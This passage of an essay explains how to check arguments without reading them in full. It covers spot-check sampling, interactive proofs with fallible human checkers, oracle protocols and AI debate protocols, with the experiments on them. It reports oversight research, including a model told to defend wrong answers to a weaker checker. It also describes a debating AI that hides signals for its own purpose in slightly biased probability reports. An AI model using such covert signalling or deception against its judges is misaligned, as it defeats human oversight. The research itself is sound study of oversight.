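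For example, suppose the prover uses a list of 101 numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and writes out its value at 10,007 points, doing the arithmetic modulo the prime 10,007. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so changing a single number on the list changes at least 99% of the values. A full construction also lets the verifier test, from a few values, whether the string encodes anything and whether the encoded proof follows the rules. With the best constructions, the verifier needs to read the same number of places however long the proof is.

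The original proof has to be formal. If it depends on an unstated premise, the verifier will probably reject it. But if someone lists a false premise among the axioms, the encoding preserves that premise and the verifier accepts the proof.

### How many draws it takes

Few arguments come in such an encoding, so a checker who can't read everything usually has to sample the argument as it stands. Suppose that a claim is true only if all $J$ requirements on a list hold, and that $k$ of them fail. A checker who draws one requirement at random misses the problem with probability $1 - k/J$. If every draw is independent and the checker may draw the same requirement twice, the chance of missing the problem $n$ times is

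$$\left(1-\frac{k}{J}\right)^n.$$

The table shows how many draws it takes to bring this chance down to 5% for a list of 100 requirements.

| Faulty requirements | Draws, repeats allowed | Draws, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 95 |
| 5 | 59 | 45 |
| 10 | 29 | 25 |

If the list has one fault, sampling with repeats takes three times as many readings as going through the whole list, which would certainly find it. Sampling without repeats takes 95 readings, only five fewer than the whole list. If there are ten faults, 29 draws are enough, even with repeats.

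As a rule of thumb, the number of draws a checker needs for a 95% chance of finding a faulty requirement is about three divided by the share that are faulty. The length of the list hardly matters. If 10% of a million invoices are wrong, 29 draws give a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Among the Los Angeles debt judgments, 32% needed an amended filing, so a reviewer would need 8 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. The reviewer would need 74 draws for the same chance of finding one of the 4% with a defect that should have stopped the judgment.

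Sampling is a bad way to check proofs because one faulty step is enough to invalidate them. In a thousand-step proof with one bad step, the checker would need 2,995 draws. So spot checks save work only when a false claim must contain many faults, or when an encoding or a test like Freivalds' has spread a single fault widely.

The draws must also be unpredictable. An arguer who knows which steps the checker will read can put a weak step elsewhere, so the checker should choose only after the arguer has committed to the whole argument.

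Even when a checker has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, more than 5% of the claims it accepts can be false. Suppose nine in ten of an arguer's claims are false and the checker accepts every true one. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts the 100 true ones and up to 45 of the 900 false ones, so as many as 31% of the accepted claims are false.

### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

So far the checker has carried out every check perfectly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim and carries out a check in each round. Let $q$ be the highest probability with which a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that they do so. The check then exposes a false claim with probability at least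 $c(1-q)$, so it passes one with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check. They accept it once the product of the $\bar q$ values for the checks so far is at or below a chosen error level $\delta$. If they run out of rounds before then, they reject it.

The guarantee holds whatever the language model answers, even if the rounds are not independent, provided each bound holds regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The proof is like following a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each check. A pass multiplies the money by $1/\bar q$, and a failure loses it all. If $\delta$ is 5%, the person accepts the claim when the gambler reaches £20. When the claim is false, the game is at best fair, so the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching £20. Because this limit covers every point in the game,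 the person can stop checking as soon as they reach the threshold.

With $q = 0.5$, as in Freivalds' test, and $c = 0.95$, we get $\bar q = 0.525$. If the language model always gives the person what they need, the bounds change as follows.

| Checks passed | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.857 |
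| 5 | 0.040 | 0.774 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.698 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.599 |

Five checks bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is then only about 77%. More checks lower that guarantee, because each one gives the person another chance to reject the claim by mistake. More accurate checking reduces both errors. If the person carried out 98% of checks correctly, then with five checks they would accept a false claim at most about 3.5% of the time and a true claim at least about 90% of the time.

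These are worst cases, which assume that a botched check always passes a false claim and always fails a true one. If a botched check instead passed any claim half the time, a true claim would pass five checks about 88% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also apply the model to a conference timetable with ten sessions. A complete list has 100 requirements. Each session needs its speakers and room to be free, which gives ten, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions must not need the same room or the same speaker at once, which gives another 90. If the organiser draws requirements at random and carries out 90% of checks correctly, the timetable must pass 332 checks to bring false acceptance down to 5%. An organiser would rather follow up suspicious answers, and can do so under the model if some rounds are reserved for random draws, but only the random draws have a known chance of finding a conflict.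 If each round has a one-in-five chance of being a random draw, the timetable must pass 1,663 checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct timetable passes them all is about $8 \times 10^{-77}$, so the organiser would do far better to read through the 100 requirements once.

### Five small checks against one complete check

Sampling looks more promising when one complete check is hard to do. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two $20 \times 20$ matrices. One person multiplies the matrices in full, and another runs Freivalds' test five times. Each has the same calculating tool and 120 units of effort, so each of the five tests gets 24 units. The targets are a bound of at most 0.05 on the chance of accepting a wrong product, and a chance of at least 0.90 of accepting a correct one.

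In the model, the higher a check's *load* (how much the person has to read and keep in mind), the less likely the person is to carry it out correctly. The outcome depends on the loads that Zhang and colleagues assume.

| Review | Assumed load | False-acceptance bound | Lowest chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 0.20 | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Five Freivalds tests | 0.010 to 0.014 each | 0.033 | 0.911 |
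| Full multiplication, lighter load | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.966 |

With a load of 0.20, the five tests meet both targets, but the full multiplication misses the first. With a load of 0.10, both methods meet both targets. The full multiplication then gives nearly the same protection against a wrong product as the five tests and is less likely to reject a correct one.

No experiment shows which load is right. The five tests take about three-quarters as many arithmetical operations as the full multiplication, 11,700 against 15,600, but their assumed loads add up to less than a third of 0.20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that counting operations can't show how hard a check is for a person. The model also favours the small checks by assuming a cap on the effect of effort on accuracy. Because 24 units already reach the cap, dividing the effort by five doesn't reduce accuracy. The comparison shows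 that several weak checks can beat one complete check, but gives no reason to expect this in a particular case.

### Questioning without prescribed checks

Zhang and colleagues report simulations rather than tests of the model on people. In the simulations, one language model answers a question and a second accepts, rejects or challenges the answer. Nothing restricts the second model's questions, so their $q$ is unknown. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer without that answer changing. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a harder collection from many fields, and the simulations used 513 of its multiple-choice questions.

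| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
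| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. Someone who only counted the challenges an answer had survived could not have told whether Haiku's acceptance was useful.

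In two further tests, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to the science questions but told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%) in the first test and 18 (9%) in the second, where Sonnet was also told that the checking model was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low, but they cover only two ways of cheating, and a false-acceptance bound has to cover all of them.

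### Asking people only a few of the questions

Many conclusions depend on judgments that no program can make. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where a person has to judge whether each passage is right. They treat the person as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. The verifier is a program meant to confirm the overall verdict while consulting the person about only a few passages.

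Ordinary interactive proofs don't work in this setting because they rely on the verifier knowing how the whole computation works. Annalisa Barbara and colleagues proved in 2025 that no efficient protocol with a single prover covers every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all, a difficulty similar to the sampling problem.

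They avoid this by assuming that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. A prover who wants a false output must falsify more than that share, so the verifier needs to check only about $1/\varepsilon$ answers, times a factor that depends on the error level. Suppose 1,000 reviewers vote 700 to 300 to approve a contract. A dishonest prover would have to misreport more than 200 votes to reverse the verdict, and asking 14 randomly chosen reviewers how they voted would expose this at least 95% of the time.

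Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgment, since people make mistakes and a result that one mistake can overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But this doesn't make an argument with many essential steps easier to check by sampling. Suppose an argument has 100 such steps and five people answer a question about each. A prover can still change the conclusion by misreporting three of the five answers about one step. Finding at least one of those three with 95% probability takes 498 random draws with replacement, about as many as the 500 answers.

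The prover must also be unable to change its story as the questions arrive. In one of their protocols, Chen and colleagues have it first send a cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers, which fixes them in advance. Guan and colleagues use the fact that when the prover is an AI model, the verifier can save its state and restore it later. They call this *rewinding*. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

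1. The prover runs the computation and fixes an encoded record of every answer and every intermediate value.
2. The verifier reads a few places in the record to test whether it encodes a consistent computation that ends in the claimed output.
3. The verifier chooses some of the oracle's questions at random and recovers the recorded answers.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself and rejects the output if any answer differs.

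Before each reading, the verifier returns the prover to its state just after it fixed the record. The prover has no memory of the other readings, so it can't adjust its replies to fit them. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, such as an outside file.

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small program that guesses the digit from six pixels, and it was right 59% of the time. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from an image and took a majority vote. As the number of queries grew from 256 to about 67 million, the median number the verifier had to make stayed between 74 and 80, with a false-acceptance bound of about one in a trillion.

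The protocol runs, but this task didn't need it. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority by asking roughly as many questions itself, without a prover. They had also chosen images for which the vote was not close, and no people took part. The protocol would be more useful for a computation that is still robust but does something complicated with the answers.

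Digital signatures remove the need for robustness. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, consider an AI system that assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights, with a physician answering medical questions along the way. If the physician signs each answer, a dishonest prover can't alter even one without forging a signature. Chiesa and colleagues prove that an efficient protocol then exists for every such computation, under a standard cryptographic assumption, and that the employer learns nothing about the records beyond the result. The employer still has to trust the physician, because a signature shows who gave an answer and not whether it is right. (Debate is another way around the impossibility result, and relies on one of two opposing provers being honest.)

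### Requirements that nobody listed

All these guarantees assume that the checks cover everything the claim depends on. In the timetable example, Zhang and colleagues have the organiser write out the complete list of requirements before questioning the language model. Their rules allow a speaker to have two sessions back to back. If the two rooms are in buildings twenty minutes apart, the speaker will miss the start of the second session, but all 100 requirements will still hold and every draw will pass.

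The model gives the right answer here if the organiser puts in the right number. For a timetable whose only fault is one that no requirement mentions, a correctly executed check always passes, so $q = 1$ and

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-1) = 1.$$

The bound is still 1 after a thousand passes. But the organiser, who believes the list is complete, will use $q = 0.99$ and calculate a bound that falls with every pass, and won't be able to detect the mistake from the results.

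The protocols with oracles have the same weakness. They can confirm that a computation used the physician's real answers, but whoever wrote the computation chose the physician's questions. If none of them is about dizziness, the employer can receive a valid proof that someone with dizzy spells is fit to work at heights.

Two people can estimate how many requirements they have missed by writing the list separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, based on how many they catch twice. If one person lists 20 requirements, the other lists 24, and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 24 / 16 = 30$. The two lists together contain 28, so about two are probably missing. The estimate assumes that the two people notice things independently and that every requirement is equally easy to notice. It will be too low if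 both overlook the same kind of requirement, as people with the same training often do.

A direct test of the result has a better chance of exposing a premise that nobody thought of, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the premises first. The investigators in the heart-drug trial counted deaths, so they could discover that the drugs were killing people even if they didn't know how the drugs did it. A rehearsal of the conference would likewise show the speaker arriving late, even if nobody had thought about the walk.

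## Letting an opponent look for the flaw

Few conclusions can be tested directly, but a checker can still bring in somebody who wants the argument to fail. Courts rely on opposing lawyers for this. Researchers in scalable oversight have a version called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system. To find out whether the opponent makes a difference, experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can question that system.

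In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems whose work people can't judge directly. The method depends on their central claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show where the claim holds.

### How the dispute narrows

A debate runs roughly as follows.

1. Both systems see the question, and each commits itself to an answer.
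2. They take turns making short statements, attacking particular points in each other's case.
3. The disputed point gets smaller, until the judge can settle it or the turns run out.
4. The judge decides that last point, and whoever was right about it wins the whole debate.

During training, the developers reward the winner of the debate, so a system that expects a good opponent should learn to give answers that survive criticism. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the system's answer. The original rules let both systems give the same answer so that neither has to lie, but many experiments assign each system a side.

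Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the judge can test whether one number is prime but can't count the primes up to 1,000. There are 168, but a debater, Alice, says 169. She must also say how many are in the lower half. She gives the right figure, 95, which commits her to 74 between 501 and 1,000. Her opponent, Bob, knows there are 73 and disputes that half. Alice now has to divide her 74 between 501–750 and 751–1,000, where the true figures are 37 and 36, so at least one of her new figures must be wrong. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it. If Alice had said 168 and counted honestly throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to dispute.

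To win, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, and a debater who switches to a better answer loses. Both rules would be harsh in an ordinary discussion, where people are supposed to learn from each other, but in a debate they keep the judge focused on a single line of argument. Judges may find the first rule hard to apply, because a vivid point can still seem convincing after the opponent has refuted a duller one.

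### What the 2018 theorem assumes

To work out what debates could decide in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast computer program $H$. Let $q$ be the question and $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ the statements, with Alice speaking first. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ rules in her favour. A judge who hears only one side can settle the questions in NP, those whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. By the theorem, a debate whose number of turns grows only polynomially with the size of the question can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long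 it takes. Interactive proofs cover the same class with a single prover, but they run into trouble when the computation depends on human judgments.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation. Bob names one result that he says doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation of $s$ operations, the judge reads at most about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for a million operations. Most of these bits identify the result Bob disputes. This count doesn't include the time a person needs to understand the disputed step.

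Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know at every round which half contains the false figure, so he must be able to count the primes himself. This is easy up to 1,000, but no computer could do it up to a number hundreds of digits long. If Bob can only guess, he will often pick the half where Alice told the truth.

### Premises that an opponent brings up

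An opponent can help the checker by raising things an argument leaves out. Irving and colleagues imagine two systems advising someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the traveller prefers because it sounds warmer. Then Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob's case relied on a premise the traveller had not considered, that the traveller could get to Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, a fact Alice's objection left out. Someone reading alone might have stopped at either point, confident in the answer.

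Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The author had assumed the documentation described the version in use, and the judge can check that in a minute without understanding the rest of the program. Someone reading the trace line by line could have approved every line, like the engineer with the 200-line report on the bridge.

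Letting an opponent look for the flaw works only if the opponent knows about the missing premise or thinks to ask about it. If the two debaters are copies of one system, they may well overlook the same things. Debaters also never dispute a premise they both believe, even if it is false.

The judge must also be able to settle the point. In 1985, a sceptical opponent could have told a panel of cardiologists that nobody had shown that suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. The objection would have been correct and valuable, but neither side had the evidence to take the debate further until someone ran a trial. Irving and colleagues similarly say that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

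The rules must also let the opponent raise the premise. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests with human debaters and judges in which each round narrowed to one of the claims made. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater then had to dispute one of them even though all were true. Barnes and Christiano added to every round the question of which answer was better given everything said in that round. The honest debater could choose to argue about that question and explain why the claims did not support the conclusion. The second expert in Ought's experiment with film reviews had no such option, and judges overlooked the missing evidence.

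Finally, the judge has to listen, and Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. Lacking the concepts used in an argument is a smaller obstacle for the judge than it seems, at least in mathematics. If the debaters agree that two things are unique and that together they determine a third, a judge may be able to see that the third is unique without knowing what any of them is.

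### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano fixed several problems with the rules of debate, but then found one they couldn't fix, the *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that quickly shows that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues:

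- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
- It has no prime factor from $X$ upwards.
- So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that one of the first two statements is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. The honest debater can at best reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can also claim that the honest proof contains a mistake in some step it can't identify.

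Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it probably contains no error, and another who says it probably does. The judge needs the debate because there isn't time to check most of the steps. Checking a few hardly helps, since every step of the honest argument and almost every step of the dishonest one is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard while the proof about the test is easy to follow, so failing to find an error means more for the proof than for the factoring. The physics questions in their experiments gave them more trouble. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could always build an obfuscated argument on these questions that looked like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had about 30 parts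 when less than half of the argument had been written out. On the smallest points, the two sides were so close that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest one.

An honest debater may not be able to convince a layperson by giving the real reason for believing the answer. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are rightly 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. An experienced engineer may look at a crack in a pier and know that it is harmless. She is using concepts that an outsider lacks, and she trusts them partly because she has seen how hundreds of other cracks turned out. To convince the outsider, she would have to build a different, much longer argument from simpler parts, and she might not be able to find a mistake in it herself.

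An AI system that has learned from an enormous number of examples may be in the same position. The judge would have to reject much of what the system rightly believes, or trust the system for some other reason, such as how well its learning carries over to new cases. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could have verified with that power. This is a much smaller class than the one in the 2018 theorem.

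An obfuscated argument contains a false statement that even a well-informed opponent can't point to. The flaw in the bridge argument is unstated, but anyone who knows about the barge can explain it in a sentence.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoid the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. Alice writes out the complete argument in steps small enough for the judge, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The debate is "doubly efficient" because both the debaters and the judge need only a realistic amount of computing. Under the protocol's assumptions, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even when limited to that amount of computing.

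This method keeps the judge's work small but can make Alice's very large. In the software example, she would have to document every piece of the program thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The method also doesn't help the engineer with the cracked pier, who has no complete argument to write out.

### Making the opponent give probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the splitting but changes who has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

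1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These probabilities imply a new figure for the whole claim. If Alice said that the estimate was too high or too low, she gains if the new figure bears her out and loses if it points the other way, in proportion to the difference.
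5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the next claim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the estimate.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Alice now has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If neither of them can find anything, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one range does, but not which. He gives each of her ten statements a 90% chance of being true and says they can't all be true, so he rejects her conclusion. If Alice picks a range, it is probably one without a factor, and Bob's 90% was too low by only ten percentage points. If she then divides that range into ten, he can give each new statement a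 99% chance. Her expected gains stay small however long she continues, because she knows no better than he does where the factor is.

This protection has a price. Bob can also attack a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, so the protocol works for an honest Alice only if her argument can tolerate small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *stability*. Suppose that the answer to each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and however the errors coincide,

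$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, in a case where two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. That gives $\rho = 4$, so if each study had at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 4% chance of changing. An argument with 100 essential steps has a much worse $\rho$ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certain failure, as under Adams's rule. Mathematical proofs, as people normally write them, are arguments of this sort.

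An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. If Alice is dishonest, a Bob using only somewhat more computing than she does can limit her average winnings, even if her argument is unstable. So the protocol limits false acceptances in every case, but it may reject correct arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. That seems right for weighing studies of a drug, but a long proof can be unstable and still be correct.

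### How much prover-estimator debate settles

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the revision appeared in July 2026.

Even in the corrected version, Bob's work grows roughly in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each split. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 with two subclaims and over a billion with ten. The protocol saves a worthwhile amount of work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. That could be true of a majority vote among dozens of studies, but Bob couldn't handle dozens of subclaims this way.

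The three researchers and Brown-Cohen proposed a replacement in October 2026. Their paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), makes further criticisms of the older guarantee. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Bob might fail on a particular one. It also ensures only that some winning Bob exists for each dishonest Alice. That Bob may depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way, which makes him harder to find by training.

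In the new protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either choose a subclaim to dispute next or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If he shows this, Alice loses at once, so the protocol rejects sensitive arguments despite the paper's title.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do and the true figure is no more than half, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on don't qualify. Bob can check one of them at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim. If she says that 50 of 99 papers qualify, a single bad paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Instead, he wins by objecting that her conclusion is too sensitive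 to a single error.

More generally, if every split is $\rho$-stable and there are $d$ rounds, Bob catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, that probability is at least one in 64, and 191 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching her. If each claim splits into 99, the full argument has nearly a million subclaims at the bottom, so this is much less work than checking them all. With 100 essential steps at each split, the method saves no work.

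Li and colleagues prove that for each question Bob can follow the same fixed procedure whatever Alice does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box, obtaining the judgments but using no information about how people reach them. To accept more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to assume something about those judgments.

All of this starts from a rule that everyone accepts in advance, in this case that a claim is true if most published papers support it. The rule relies on the unstated premise that published papers are representative of all results. Researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished, so most published papers could support a false claim. Neither of Bob's two options lets him point this out. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify that the subclaims, if true, would establish the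 claim, but people got this judgment wrong in Ought's experiment.

### What else the transcript conveys

Holland and colleagues' September 2026 model is a version of doubly-efficient debate in which an AI system wins honestly while serving a purpose of its own. At each step the system, Alice, reports a probability, and the judge rules against her only if her opponent, Bob, objects and her figure is off by more than a set margin. This margin lets Alice report figures slightly too high to signal one thing and slightly too low to signal another, and still win.

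Holland and colleagues suggest that Bob should also look for a consistent lean across several rounds, since figures that are all slightly high are suspicious even if each is acceptable. This limits how much Alice can do undetected but doesn't stop her completely. The researchers measured how much the transcript reveals about a hidden question. They did not test whether judges notice it or change their beliefs, though judges plausibly could. For example, a debater arguing correctly that a drug works could choose, from many true examples, the ones that make a rival company look careless. The judge would reach the right verdict on the drug but might also form an opinion of the company that nobody had argued for or challenged.

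### Judges who could not see the text

Most early experiments gave the judge too little information. In the 2018 paper, the judge was a small program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images if the dishonest player had to name a false digit at the start. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest player could change its answer during the game.

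In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories. Human judges, who saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose, were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, again hiding the story from the judges. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had only the question. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, compared with 48% for those who had only the question. Judges were also right more often with debate than with consultancy.

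These results show that opponents can point a judge to decisive evidence the judge hasn't seen. That is useful for a judge with a 55-page file and four minutes. But someone who had read the story could easily have answered many of the questions, so the experiments provide little evidence about judges who have all the material and still can't work out the answer. According to the background section of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

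Consultancy was also easy to beat, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would have been right 50% of the time. In *open consultancy* the system argues for its own answer, as an AI adviser normally would, so a judge who believes a system that is usually right does well without checking anything.

### Judges who could not do the task

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate with weaker language models judging stronger ones. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and logic, as well as questions about texts hidden from the judges. When the judges could see the whole problem, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

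*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, describes a test closer to the present problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it to a judge, who could see everything except the answer key. In debate, a critic also gave its view, and was free to agree with the solution. The table reports macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones.

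| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone (%) | Change in score from open consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts under debate that the judge had checked itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2 | +14.0 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5 | +14.0 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0 | +1.4 | 31 |
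| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0 | −0.2 | 53 |

In the first pairing, the score rose from 69.2 under consultancy to 83.3 under debate, although a simpler set of instructions for the judge halved the gain. The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less for themselves once they had a critic's assessment. These differences may not explain results elsewhere, since there were only five pairings.

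Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the full debate, so the gains did not come from narrowing a dispute round by round. Adding a second consultant who argued for its own solution did not reliably help, so the benefit came from having someone else look for faults. The experiment therefore supports independent review, but it doesn't test the repeated splitting that the theorems are about.

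It does offer some evidence on unstated premises. Someone arguing that a program works usually covers the inputs they thought of and assumes the program handles the rest. A critic can name an input on which the program fails, and a judge who couldn't have found that input can work through it. Few other subjects have counterexamples this easy to check.

The evidence from people is less encouraging. In a Modulo Research study of confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people specialist questions about law, surgery and Lojban that they were unlikely to answer well alone. Everyone could talk to a chatbot, and half also read a one-turn debate, with an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers.

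| | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 75 |
| People with the chatbot | 69 |
| People with the chatbot and the two arguments | 73 |

People who read both arguments did about as well as if they had accepted whatever the chatbot said. This was a weak form of debate, because neither side could respond to the other. In the main study, which had 106 participants and did not use debate, half received AI-written suggestions for researching an answer online. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, while the AI system's own answers were right 75% of the time.

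Some participants said they became more confident in the system because they had found nothing that contradicted it. A good opponent could have shown them what they had missed. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy. In a more recent experiment by Carro and colleagues, two debaters helped people where a single adviser had not, but only modestly.

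## Having a machine check the proof

The judge of a debate still has to settle the last disputed point, and people often get it wrong. For mathematical arguments, a program can do that job. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it doesn't accept a step just because it looks obvious.

### How the check works

Here is the argument about the bridge, written in Lean.

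```lean
theorem bridge (Carried Unweakened Holds : Prop)
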